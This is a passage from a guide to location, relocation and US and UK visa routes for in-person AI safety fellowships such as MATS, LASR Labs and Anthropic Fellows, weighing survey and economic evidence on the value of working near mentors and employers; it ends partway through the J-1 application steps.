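# Location, relocation and visas for in-person AI safety fellowships

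## What are in-person AI safety fellowships, and where are they held?

An AI safety fellowship is a funded period of mentored research on AI safety or AI governance, usually full-time and 8 to 16 weeks long. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. AI governance deals with the laws, institutions and company policies that affect these risks. Most fellows are early in a research career or moving from another field. They join a cohort, work on a project with an experienced researcher as mentor, and usually finish with a paper or report. For an in-person fellowship, they also move to the city where the program has its office. Most established programs are in Berkeley in California, London, or Cambridge in England.

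In-person AI safety fellowships have few formal requirements, but admission is competitive. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is open to applicants of any nationality who are at least 18 and requires no previous experience in AI safety, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. LASR Labs, a London program, has taken undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, put acceptance rates at programs of this kind between 1 and 5 percent, and at about 3 percent for Pivotal, their own London program. At those rates it makes sense to apply to several programs, which will often be in two countries.

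Much of the difficulty with visas arises because fellows can be hard to classify under immigration law. The United States and the United Kingdom sort most short-term arrivals into students, workers, exchange participants and visitors. Someone who does full-time research on a stipend, in an office that may belong to neither a university nor an employer, can partly resemble each. Fellows are not students in the usual sense. MATS, for instance, is independent of the University of California, Berkeley, and issues no student cards. Most programs don't describe fellows as employees either.

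### The main program and the extension

The main program is the fixed-length part of a fellowship, which the whole cohort does together. At MATS it lasts 10 to 12 weeks, at 40 hours a week. Applicants first choose broad research areas ("tracks") and then streams within them, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Applicants and streams rank each other, and a matching process uses the rankings to produce a single offer. During the program, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end.

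Other programs use those weeks differently. LASR Labs participants spend a "week 0" considering a handful of candidate projects. LASR then sorts them into teams of three or four, and each team spends the remaining 12 weeks on one academic paper. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, gives fellows two weeks to explore the field before they choose their own question, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

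Some programs offer some of their fellows an extension, which is a further funded period after the main program. At MATS, extensions last 6 or 12 months and typically begin about two weeks after the main program ends. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and in recent cohorts about 80 percent of fellows who applied for an extension were accepted. Pivotal offers up to six months, and Häberli and colleagues report an acceptance rate of about 90 percent for the last cohort. According to an earlier Pivotal announcement, about 70 percent of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions. That figure is a better guide to how much of a cohort stays on, because acceptance rates exclude fellows who never apply. ERA, the Cambridge program, has funded full-time positions of six months or more for its top fellows. LASR Labs and GovAI don't advertise extensions in their calls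 for winter 2027.

Programs also change how they divide a fellowship between the main program and the extension. Constellation, a nonprofit that runs a research center in Berkeley, has a main fellowship called Astra. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists a three-month main program for the January 2026 cohort and an extension to the end of June. The cohort that began in September 2026 has a single five-month program, somewhat longer than the usual range.

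For a foreign fellow, the extension matters as much as the main program because it can lengthen a twelve-week stay to fifteen months, and permission to stay for the twelve weeks may not cover the rest. The location can also change, since MATS lets extension fellows work from Berkeley, London or Washington, D.C., or remotely if the mentor agrees. Fellows need to check dates with the program before planning a visa around them. MATS lists December as the start of the extension for its winter 2027 cohort, but that cannot be right because the cohort's main program ends in April. The December date probably belongs to the autumn cohort.

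### Why in person is the default

Most programs treat remote work as an exception. Pivotal allows it only in exceptional circumstances, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* only in rare cases. MATS decides case by case, mainly on the mentor's preference. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, for people who already work full-time on AI safety, is the strictest. It has no remote option, and Constellation expects fellows to be at the workspace at least three days a week on average.

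The organizers give much the same reason. MATS says a core part of the experience comes from day-to-day contact with the cohort and others in the field, and Constellation counts working in person alongside more than 100 researchers and experts among the main benefits of a visit. Mentoring can be done remotely through an hour a week and some Slack messages, and many MATS mentors are open to remote fellows, so the main reason to relocate is to be around the other people there.

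Some streams are different. Fellows with the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, work in its offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, which would be harder to do from another continent. Still, neither MATS nor Constellation supports its reason with a comparison of remote and in-person fellows. Their reasons reflect the judgment of people who have run many cohorts, which deserves some weight but is not a measured effect.

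The AI companies are less strict about in-person attendance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared workspaces for its fellows in Berkeley and London but also accepts remote fellows in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Even remote fellows must be physically in one of those three countries and have permission to work there. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship gives fellows workspace at Constellation and also allows remote participation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

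### The programs in late 2026

The table shows each program's latest cohort with dates announced by October 2026. LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI, is a shared office for safety organizations and fellowships.

| Program | City | Latest cohort and length | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley and London | January 19 to April 10, 2027; 12 weeks | Mentored projects in seven tracks, from empirical and theoretical research to policy, security and biosecurity |
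| Anthropic Fellows | Berkeley and London workspaces, or remote within the US, UK or Canada | From January 2027; 4 months | Mostly empirical research on questions that Anthropic mentors propose |
| Constellation: Astra | Berkeley; UK-based fellows can use LISA | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027; 5 months | Machine learning research on safety, or strategy and governance |
| Constellation: Visiting Fellowship | Berkeley | Fall 2026; 3 to 6 months | The fellow's own existing work on AI safety |
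| LASR Labs | London (LISA) | January 11 to April 9, 2027; 13 weeks | A technical paper by a team of three or four |
| Pivotal | London (LISA) | June 29 to August 28, 2026; 9 weeks | Mentored projects in technical safety, governance, technical governance, or AI and biology |
| GovAI | London | January 18 to April 9, 2027; 12 weeks | Governance research of the fellow's choice, or applied projects |
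| ERA | Cambridge, UK | January 18 to March 26, 2027; 10 weeks | AI governance, technical governance or technical safety |

Constellation gives only the months for Astra; the exact days come from Granted AI, a funding database that copied them from the official announcement. Isaac O (2026), in *Astra Fellowship 2027*, advertised a five-month round in Berkeley on September 16, but Constellation's fellowship page offers only a form for expressions of interest. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, lists five Anthropic tracks, including one on economics and policy, so not every Anthropic fellow trains or tests models. GovAI's applied projects come from GovAI itself or from partners. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the UK government's AI Security Institute was among those that proposed projects in summer 2026. Pivotal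 also scheduled a nine-week Frontier Biodefense Fellowship in London from August 3 to October 2, 2026, which tobias h announced on the forum LessWrong.

The Visiting Fellowship only loosely fits the definition of a fellowship. Its fellows bring their own work, have no mandatory activities and receive no stipend, although Constellation covers their housing, travel and meals. It belongs in the table because it brings researchers to the same building for about the same length of time, and a border officer would ask them similar questions.

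Two offices host many of the programs in the table. Constellation's center houses Astra and the Visiting Fellowship, and Constellation also runs the Berkeley workspace for Anthropic's fellows and handles their applications. An applicant choosing between two Berkeley programs may therefore be choosing between different mentors and visa terms in the same building. In London, LASR Labs and Pivotal both work from LISA, and Astra fellows who live in the UK can work there too. GovAI has its own office.

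Winter programs also start at about the same time, so someone with two offers has to choose one, which often means choosing between countries. LASR Labs, GovAI, ERA and MATS all start between January 11 and January 19, 2027, and Anthropic's next cohort starts the same month. Applicants have to plan early, because MATS closed applications on September 6, ERA on September 13 and LASR Labs on September 20, while Anthropic set October 18 as the deadline for its January cohort. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes annual or twice-yearly cycles with short application windows as the normal pattern.

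### Four distinctions behind the visa rules

Fellowship announcements use words like "visa", "support" and "stipend" fairly loosely. Immigration officials use them more strictly, so an applicant who assumes an announcement uses the strict meanings can end up with an offer they can't take.

A visa lets a fellow travel to a country's border and ask to enter. The government issues it before the journey, usually through a consulate or an online application. On arrival, a border officer can still question the fellow about the purpose of the trip and refuse entry. Nationals of some countries need no visa for a short visit and only obtain an online authorization before boarding. They can face the same questions on arrival, with fewer documents to support their answers.

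A visitor comes for a limited time and a limited set of activities, and has no general right to take a job. A worker has work authorization (the "right to work" in Britain), which is legal permission to work through citizenship, residence or a visa that allows it. Fellows resemble both. They partly choose their own research, as a visiting academic might, but they do it full-time at a desk provided for them, with a mentor and a deadline. Programs also differ in how they treat this work. MATS describes itself as a scientific and educational seminar and an independent research program, GovAI can sponsor temporary work visas, and Anthropic requires full-time work authorization. Fellows at these three programs could do very similar research and still belong to three different categories, because the category depends on how the government defines the activity, regardless of what the program calls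 it.

A visa sponsor is an organization, licensed or designated by the government, that takes formal responsibility for a person's visa. It issues the papers the application depends on and has duties to the government while the person is in the country. An invitation letter, which anyone can write, is evidence that the program exists and expects the applicant. It can help, but it doesn't create a visa category or make anyone responsible for the visa. "Visa support" can mean either sponsorship or a letter. ERA's winter call promises visa support without naming a route, the Visiting Fellowship offers guidance through the process, and LASR Labs names a specific scheme. The sponsor may be a separate organization that works with the program, so it is useful to ask the organizer whose name will be on the sponsorship papers.

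A **salary** is an employee's pay for work, while a **stipend or grant** supports someone during research or training, generally without an employment contract. MATS tells fellows to treat its money as a private grant from a nonprofit for independent research and participation in an educational seminar, on which they may owe tax where they are tax residents. GovAI pays what it calls a salary. Anthropic pays a stipend but expects 40 hours a week in return and gives access to benefits, so a stipend can come with terms that resemble employment. The difference can affect tax, employment rights and the type of visa a fellow needs. The label alone doesn't settle any of these, because officials can also consider what the fellow does, for whom, and on what terms.

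### How the city changes the rules for one applicant

Renata, a hypothetical applicant, is a software engineer in Recife and a Brazilian citizen with no right to work in the United States or the United Kingdom. MATS offers her a place for January, and her mentor is happy with either Berkeley or London. If she chooses Berkeley, MATS can arrange a J-1, the US visa for exchange visitors. If she chooses London for the same project, MATS offers no visa support, so she has to find a lawful route under British rules herself. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates drop to 20 hours a week, but Renata could not do this in Berkeley because she would need a J-1.

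If LASR Labs also accepted her, she would be in London, as in her second MATS option, but her legal position would be quite different. The program would help her seek a visa under the Government Authorised Exchange scheme, a temporary work route that needs a sponsor. An offer from ERA would move her to Cambridge, where her rent would differ but the same national immigration rules would apply. She could not take a place with Anthropic in Berkeley, in London or from her flat in Recife unless she first obtained work authorization in one of the three countries on her own.

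If Renata had a British passport through her mother, she could take any of the London or Cambridge offers without a visa, and Anthropic's program would open to her in the UK. She would still need the J-1 for Berkeley, so London would replace California as the easier place to take up her MATS offer.

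## What does a fellow gain from being near mentors and employers?

Even if visas were no obstacle, Renata would still have to decide whether to spend the twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. Programs expect that fellows who move will do better research and find work in the field more easily. Both expectations are reasonable, but these benefits would come from several kinds of contact, some of which depend on the city much more than others.

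The most obvious gain is contact with the mentor. A fellow who sits near her mentor can show him an odd result the same afternoon, while a remote fellow may save it for the weekly call. This only helps if the mentor is in the building, and a fellow who flies to California can still end up talking to her mentor by video. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) gives support for fellows with remote mentors as one reason to employ research managers.

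Fellows need a shared office to learn from their cohort, but it could be almost anywhere. Rocket, Gil and colleagues, who reviewed MATS's summer 2023 cohort, quote a fellow who thought that talking about research all day had improved the pace of iteration "perhaps by a factor of 3". That is one person's guess, and probably a generous one, but a speedup is plausible because someone at the next desk has often tried the approach already or knows the paper that rules it out.

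In an office shared with other organizations, fellows also meet researchers outside their cohort by chance. Much of what these researchers know isn't public yet, such as which ideas have failed and who is about to publish. A fellow who hears over lunch that another group has nearly finished the same project as hers can save a month of work.

Being known to employers depends most on the city. A mentor can write a reference from anywhere, but a fellow who gives talks and goes to dinners near several employers may finish with four or five people who can vouch for her. The case for attending in person is therefore separate from the case for going to Berkeley. A fellow in a good Cambridge cohort could learn most of what she would from peers in Berkeley, but she would not be near the same employers.

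### Who works where

Most mentors work for the organizations that later hire fellows, so mentors and employers are mostly in the same places. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, GovAI and several smaller groups.

| Area | Employers and research groups | Shared offices and program space |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Berkeley | Anthropic; OpenAI; METR, which measures what AI models can do; Redwood Research, which studies how to use models safely when they can't be trusted; the Alignment Research Center | Constellation; FAR Labs |
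| London | Google DeepMind; London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic; the AI Security Institute; GovAI; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior | LISA |
| Cambridge, UK | University research centers, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | ERA |
| Washington, D.C. | Congress and federal agencies; policy institutes, such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | A MATS location for extensions |

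The San Francisco Bay Area has the largest group of safety employers, and a program there can introduce fellows to many of them quickly. During its ten-week winter 2023–24 program, MATS arranged a lunch at FAR Labs, a dinner at Constellation and a career fair with 12 organizations. Some fellows were dissatisfied with the lunch, though, mainly because there were so many fellows and so few people from the host office.

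London has employers that a fellow in Berkeley might not meet. MATS left Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and GovAI out when it asked its summer 2023 cohort which organizations they wanted at a career fair, because it knew of no representatives in Berkeley then. London has also become more important to AI employers since. Bowden (2026), in *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*, relays a report by The Times that OpenAI will expand its team of 30 researchers there into its largest research hub outside the United States. OpenAI has not given a staffing target. Bowden puts Google DeepMind's UK workforce at 2,000.

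Neither number is a count of safety jobs. The 2,000 covers Google DeepMind's whole UK workforce, and OpenAI's expanded office is meant to develop its most advanced models. The planned expansion makes London a better place to meet OpenAI staff, but a fellow who wants a safety role there would need to find out which teams are moving.

Mentors and employers are distributed differently across cities. The listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* placed most fellows in Berkeley and only a few mentors in the UK. MATS fellows who choose London typically want to be with their mentor or prefer to work in the UK. A mentor may not work where their company has its headquarters; Google DeepMind, for example, has researchers in California as well as London. It is therefore useful to ask mentors where they will be working during the program, and on how many days.

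Cambridge has far fewer employers. London is about 50 minutes away by train, so a fellow could go there for an evening talk but probably not for lunch every day. Washington is mainly useful for governance fellows. Someone who wants to work on American legislation would meet more future colleagues there than in Berkeley, but none of the fellowships covered here runs its main program there.

### What MATS has measured

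MATS has published more about its cohorts than most programs, and its 2023 and 2024 retrospectives come closest to comparing in-person and remote fellows, though the program was smaller then. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows, 50 in person and 10 remote. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63, five of them remote throughout, and 56 of the 63 answered the final survey.

In both cohorts, MATS asked fellows at the start and end how many professionals in the field they would feel comfortable approaching for advice. The median increase was 4.5 people in the summer and 5 in the winter. Winter fellows also reported a median of five more potential collaborators. Remote fellows reported smaller increases, so Rocket and colleagues thought the networking events had helped. They give no separate figures for remote fellows, and an average over five or fewer people would be weak evidence anyway.

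The measure is also noisy. Fellows couldn't see their first answer when they gave the second, and one reported 30 contacts at first and 20 after a summer of networking. New contacts could include other fellows, so a fellow who shared an office with more than 50 others could gain five contacts without meeting anyone from another organization.

MATS had a larger sample for seminars. Of the 23 in summer 2023, 11 were in person, 11 were remote and one was hybrid. Fellows rated the in-person seminars 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0088). But MATS didn't assign formats at random. The in-person speakers mostly lived in the Bay Area, and fellows chose which talks to attend, so Rocket and colleagues treat the comparison as confounded.

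The median winter fellow rated both mentorship and the office a "significant portion" of the program's value, but connections outside the cohort a "small portion". Mentorship was the most valuable part for 38 percent, and half of the rest chose their peers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports similar results after more time had passed, based on responses from 72 alumni of the first four cohorts (46 percent). Of these, 82 percent rated their peers as the most valuable part or a significant part of the program, and 72 percent rated mentorship that highly. Sixty-three percent had met a research collaborator through MATS, while 15 percent had made none of the kinds of connection the survey covered.

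These answers are stronger evidence for working in the same place as the cohort than for being in any particular city. They may understate the city's value, because a contact made at a dinner in February could lead to a job the following year, after the survey has closed. More than half of alumni didn't answer the later survey, so the results may also over-represent people who enjoyed the program and stayed in touch.

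Fellows who are new to the field may gain the most from moving. In the summer cohort, Rocket and colleagues found that fellows who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organization credited more of the program's value to mentorship, after allowing for how highly they rated their mentors. They infer that people who already had connections in the field gained less from their peers and the Berkeley community. The result is exploratory and comes from only 60 people, but it makes sense that someone who has never met a safety researcher would gain more from an office full of them than someone who worked in one last year.

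Of the 25 fellows accepted for the extension from the summer cohort, 16 worked at LISA in London, two at FAR Labs in Berkeley and seven remotely. Of the 36 accepted from the winter cohort, 56 percent went to LISA, 11 percent stayed in Berkeley and the rest worked remotely. Neither retrospective compares what the three groups produced, and the groups would be hard to compare because fellows had their own reasons for choosing where to work.

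### How many fellows find jobs?

Anthropic's program has the clearest link to a particular employer. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that 25 to 50 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from the company, and a copy of Anthropic's own posting gives the same range. An earlier Anthropic posting put offers at over 40 percent, while the company's Alignment Science blog reports that over 35 percent of past fellows joined full-time. These figures are compatible, because some fellows decline offers and the range probably reflects differences between cohorts. The first cohort had room for only 10 to 15 people, so the difference between 25 and 50 percent would be three or four fellows.

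Mentoring could explain an offer rate this high, regardless of location. Anthropic staff mentor the fellows for four months on questions the company cares about, so by the end they know far more about each fellow than they could learn from an interview. Remote fellows have Anthropic mentors too. The most useful comparison would be between the offer rates for remote fellows and for those in Berkeley and London, because all three groups have the same employer and program. Anthropic's postings don't include the rate for remote fellows.

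MATS counts alumni who work anywhere in the field. According to a recent MATS announcement, 80 percent of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded a safety startup that is still active. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gave about the same figure for alumni in general, with no cutoff. The cutoff excludes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find a job and some of whom may still be on an extension.

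Clay's independent count, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, produced a similar figure. It covered the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and estimated that around 80 percent of alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay calls the estimate directional. He used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye what counted as safety work, and could include only people who had listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field soon afterwards are probably less likely to do.

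Clay also found that about 20 percent of alumni of ERA, in Cambridge, went on to another fellowship, compared with 7 percent of alumni of MATS, in Berkeley. Clay's reading is that ERA takes people at an earlier stage. If so, the gap would exist even if both programs were in the same city, and it wouldn't show that being in Berkeley helps fellows find jobs.

Selection affects all of these figures. MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made 120 offers for summer 2026, or roughly 5 percent, according to an unsigned analysis of its application data. People who get through that process would often have done well elsewhere. Of the winter 2023–24 fellows, 13 percent expected that without MATS they would have been doing alignment research with another mentor, and 24 percent that they would have been doing it alone. A fellow's city also depends on the mentor, and a mentor with strong connections in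 Berkeley will share some of them wherever the fellow works.

Alumni named skills more often than connections in a survey of 123 respondents from the third quarter of 2025, which the same unsigned analysis covers. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the written summary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but skill has the highest count of any single answer. Participation was voluntary, and the analysis warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

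MATS could use its own records to better estimate what fellows gain from being near mentors and employers. It offers London as a fallback to fellows who can't get a US visa, and it could compare them with fellows from the same streams who went to Berkeley. This would remove much of the selection bias, because a visa refusal usually has little to do with research ability. Some bias would remain, because fellows whose nationality made it hard to get a US visa could also find it harder to take a US job later.

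### Evidence from other workplaces

Economists have studied the effects of distance in universities, software teams and whole industries, often where chance or a building closure decided who worked near whom. None of these studies covers AI safety fellows, but their designs are much stronger than that of an alumni survey.

The study closest to a networking event is *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017). The experiment, at Harvard Medical School, randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Two researchers who attended the same session were 75 percent more likely to apply for the grant together. The absolute increase was small because any given pair was unlikely to apply together to begin with.

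This approach carries over well to a fellowship, because 90 minutes easily fits into twelve weeks. The result also weakens the case for simply putting people in the same city, since these researchers already worked for the same institution in the same area and still hadn't found each other. Organized introductions helped them connect, and a program can arrange those wherever it is.

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) covers longer periods. Asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris forced laboratories to move, with limited say over their new neighbors. Labs that ended up in the same place became 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. When neighboring labs were moved apart, their collaboration didn't suffer.

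The size of the first effect probably doesn't carry over to fellows, since the labs had years to get to know their neighbors and a fellow has about three months. The second result is more useful. If it holds for fellows, distance matters most before two people start working together, so a fellow who meets her collaborators during the main program could go home for the extension without losing much.

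*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studies work that most resembles a technical fellow's daily work. It covers software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers who worked in the same building as all their teammates received 22 percent more online feedback on their code than engineers with teammates in the other building. Most of this advantage disappeared when everyone went home during the pandemic, which suggests that it came from sitting together and not from the kind of engineer on each team.

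Feedback took time from coding, so engineers who sat together wrote less code, especially the senior ones. They also got smaller raises at first and larger ones later. A fellow is like the junior engineer, but she has to present results after twelve weeks, when the lost output may be more visible than the benefit of the feedback. Mentors, like the senior engineers, give up time for their own work. In MATS's winter 2023–24 survey, 95 percent of mentors expected that time spent on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects.

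*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023), the largest study of research teams, analyzed 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half century. It found that teams spread across different places were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. Members of distant teams worked together more on late, technical tasks and less on conceiving the idea and designing the research.

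This is a correlation, and teams form across distance for reasons that could also affect their results. Few fellows will produce a breakthrough in twelve weeks anyway. The finding about how teams divide tasks is more relevant, because fellowships go through the same stages. It suggests that being present matters most while a team is choosing its question, as in "week 0" at LASR Labs, and less once experiments are running.

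*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) provides the best evidence about cities themselves. Ten cities accounted for 70 percent of inventors in computer science. When inventors moved to a place with more people in their field, they produced about 0.7 percent more patents for every 10 percent increase in the size of the cluster. At that rate, a cluster three times as large would raise an inventor's output by about 8 percent. After the decline of Kodak, the dominant employer in Rochester, New York, inventors there who had never worked for Kodak became about a fifth less productive compared with inventors elsewhere.

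Of all these results, Moretti's needs the most caution. His inventors were established professionals who lived in a cluster for years, and patents are a different kind of output from a first safety paper. An 8 percent increase would also be impossible to notice in one person's twelve weeks of work. The study gives a fellow a reason to think about where to spend her career, but it is weak evidence about which city is better for a twelve-week fellowship.

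### The case for taking part remotely

Someone with young children, a sick parent or a refused visa may only be able to do a fellowship remotely. For them, even half the usual benefit would be much better than no fellowship. MATS accepts part of this argument in its case-by-case decisions, and says mentors are especially open to remote fellows with family or other obligations.

Much of a fellowship also works remotely. The median winter 2023–24 fellow spent only two hours a week in contact with their mentor, and some networking takes just a short trip. The winter cohort gave its highest event rating to EA Global: Bay Area, a conference for people involved in effective altruism. Attendees have to be admitted, but they don't have to live in Berkeley. A remote fellow could fly in for a few days and meet many of the same people.

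*Hybrid Working from Home Improves Retention without Damaging Performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 1,612 employees at the travel company Trip.com. Some came to the office five days a week, while others could work from home on two of those days. Over the next two years, the groups did equally well in performance reviews and promotions, and a third fewer people quit in the hybrid group. Everyone still spent at least three days a week with their colleagues, which is about what Constellation asks of its visiting fellows. The trial is therefore a good argument against requiring five days in the office, but it offers little support for working from another continent.

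A fellow who attends in person gains peers who would be missing from a video call with a mentor. Fellows rate their peers at least as highly as their mentors, and peers are harder to replace because much of their help is unplanned. A winter fellow who described the mentoring as remote had meetings of 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and did the project "mostly alone with the help of others". In-person fellows can have inattentive mentors too, but they have people nearby to ask.

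Remote work can also affect the rest of the team. Emanuel and colleagues found that engineers who sat together gave each other less feedback when even one teammate was distant, possibly because the whole team moved its conversations online. A mentor who refuses a single remote fellow in a stream of four may be protecting the feedback that the other three get.

When a program turns away someone who can't travel, it also loses less than that person does. Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants who just missed a place as generally quite talented, so MATS can usually fill a place with someone nearly as good who can come. This is a fair defense of the in-person default from the program's side, but it doesn't help the person who has to stay at home, and it is weaker when a mentor needs a rare skill that only one applicant has.

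On this evidence, moving is probably most useful to a newcomer whose mentor and cohort will both be in the office, and much less useful to someone who already knows the field or whose mentor lives elsewhere. Fellows who can travel for only part of the program may also be able to choose which part. MATS sometimes lets people with urgent prior commitments arrive late or leave early. Leaving early is probably less disruptive, because a fellow who does so has already chosen her project and met the people she will work with.

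## How can a foreign fellow enter the United States, and what can stop them?

Roughly half of MATS fellows are international, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, so Renata would not be unusual in Berkeley. But she would need an immigration category that fits full-time research on a stipend. The possible options are ESTA, the B-1 business visa, the J-1 exchange visa, and the work permission available to some foreign students at American universities. They differ in what the fellow may do, who may pay her and how long she can stay.

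### Visiting on ESTA or a B-1

The B-1 is for people who come to the United States on business without taking a job there. Besides obvious business activities such as negotiating a contract, the State Department's manual for consular officers lists independent research and scientific or educational seminars as permitted. MATS describes itself in nearly the same words, and in its FAQ as of December 2025, it gave this description as the reason foreign fellows could apply for a B-1.

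Nationals of about 40 countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and most of the European Union, can do the same things without a visa under the Visa Waiver Program. They apply online through ESTA, which took three days according to that FAQ. Some can't use the program. For example, a German who has visited Iran, Iraq or Syria since March 2011 generally needs a B-1 visa instead. Brazil isn't in the program, so Renata would need a visa.

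Neither a B-1 visa nor ESTA requires a sponsor. B-1 applicants fill in the online visa form (DS-160), pay a fee and attend an interview at a US consulate. They normally bring the program's invitation letter and evidence that they have a home and work to return to. ESTA travelers skip the interview, but the first official to ask them about the fellowship may be an officer at the airport.

The stipend is the hardest part to fit into these rules. A business visitor can't take a salary from a US source, although a host may cover travel and living expenses. Congress made an exception for academic honoraria, but the exception covers no more than nine days at any one institution. For a business visitor to receive a twelve-week stipend, it therefore has to count as something other than pay for work.

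MATS used to tell fellows that it could not provide funding itself and that AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, would pay their $14,400 stipend as a private grant. That money could reasonably count as a grant, since fellows had no employer and did their own research. But they also worked 40 hours a week with a mentor, and the stipend came on top of free housing, travel and weekday meals, so it would be hard to call it reimbursement. Border officers could disagree about such a case. Constellation's Visiting Fellowship, which covers expenses and pays no stipend, fits the visitor rules more easily.

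The length of the main program is less of a problem. MATS's winter program runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, which is 82 days if both dates count. ESTA allows up to 90 days, so a fellow would have eight days in total for arriving early or leaving late. A weekend trip to Mexico generally wouldn't restart the 90-day count.

A six-month program extension wouldn't fit within a B-1 or ESTA stay. If it started two weeks after the main program, it would end around October 24, day 279. MATS gave 180 days as the longest stay on a B-1, and that would run out in mid-July. ESTA travelers also generally can't extend a stay or change status from inside the country. A fellow could fly home and return for another 90 days, but an officer who saw the two trips close together might conclude that she was living in the United States.

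### What the J-1 allows

The J-1 visa lets exchange visitors receive money for their research. Nice's *J-1 Research Scholar*, a May 2026 guide for immigration lawyers, explains that the main research category has no specific salary requirement. The money can come from the sponsor, the host, a grant or, in some cases, the researcher's own savings. The sponsor has to confirm that it covers the researcher's living costs and that she has access to suitable health insurance. A MATS fellow, who receives $1,600 a week and free housing, should easily meet the living-cost requirement.

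A program can issue J-1 papers only if the State Department has designated it as a sponsor. Most sponsors in the research category are universities, but a few nonprofits act as "umbrella" sponsors for researchers at other organizations. According to Nice, these include the American Immigration Council, Cultural Vistas, CENET and CIEE. At least one of them, Cultural Vistas, is looking for hosts in this field. *Leveraging the J-1 Research Scholar and Short-Term Scholar Programs for AI Research*, which it published, recommends both J-1 categories in its title to companies that do serious AI research.

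MATS doesn't name its sponsor in its FAQ or its calls for applications. Fellows should ask who the sponsor is, because it makes the first decision on their case and can set conditions beyond the government's. They should also ask which J-1 category the sponsor plans to use, since five categories could fit a short research program, depending on the fellow.

| J-1 category | Who can use it | Longest stay | Main drawback for a fellow |
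|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scholar | Researchers, normally with at least a bachelor's degree | 5 years | A two-year wait before another stay as a Research Scholar |
| Short-Term Scholar | Researchers and others with similar education or accomplishments | 6 months | No extension |
| Specialist | Experts in a specialized field | 1 year | Many fellows are too junior |
| Trainee | People with a degree and a year of related work abroad, or five years of work and no degree | 18 months | The host must write a detailed training plan |
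| Intern | Students at foreign universities, and people who graduated within the past 12 months | 12 months | The same training plan |

The Research Scholar category matches a fellowship most closely. The U.S. Department of State's *Research Scholar* defines it as a category for people who come mainly to conduct research, or to observe or consult on research projects, at research institutions, company laboratories, universities and similar places. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that sponsors its own visitors, gives the minimum stay as three weeks. A twelve-week fellowship is therefore long enough, and the five-year maximum leaves room for an extension.

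A Short-Term Scholar could also complete the main program, but she would have to leave after six months. The sponsor picks the category before the fellow knows whether she will get an extension. If she comes as a Research Scholar and goes home in April, she can't return in that category for two years. Berkeley Lab calls the five years "use or lose". If she comes as a Short-Term Scholar, she avoids the wait but can't stay for the extension. Since most MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, Research Scholar looks like the better default for anyone who hopes to stay.

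Some people MATS would accept don't qualify for the Research Scholar category. MATS has no degree requirement, while Nice describes the category as open to people with at least a bachelor's degree in a science or technology field. SHRM's *J-1 Research Scholar*, from an association of human resources professionals, also calls for expertise, such as enrollment in a PhD program, earlier publications or several years in the field. Renata has worked as a software engineer for years, so she could probably make a case based on experience. A second-year undergraduate would have to look at the Intern category. A governance fellow might need a different sponsor, because Nice writes about science and technology research. The State Department's definition isn't limited to those fields.

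MATS does not say why it bars J-1 holders from participating part-time. The reason is probably a minimum number of weekly hours set by the sponsor or the visa category. SHRM requires at least 32 hours a week, and federal rules set the same minimum for trainees and interns.

Some J-1 holders must also spend two years in their home country before they can get certain other US visas, which matters mainly to those who want to work in the US afterwards.

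### From offer to arrival

MATS plans to send its winter offers in early to mid-November. If Renata accepted, she would then have to complete these steps before January 19:

1. She sends the sponsor her passport, proof of her education and evidence of her funding. The sponsor reviews them and may interview her by webcam.
2. The sponsor creates a record for her in SEVIS, the government database of foreign students and exchange visitors, and issues form DS-2019. This certificate shows her J-1 category, field of research, funding and program dates. She can't apply for the visa without it.
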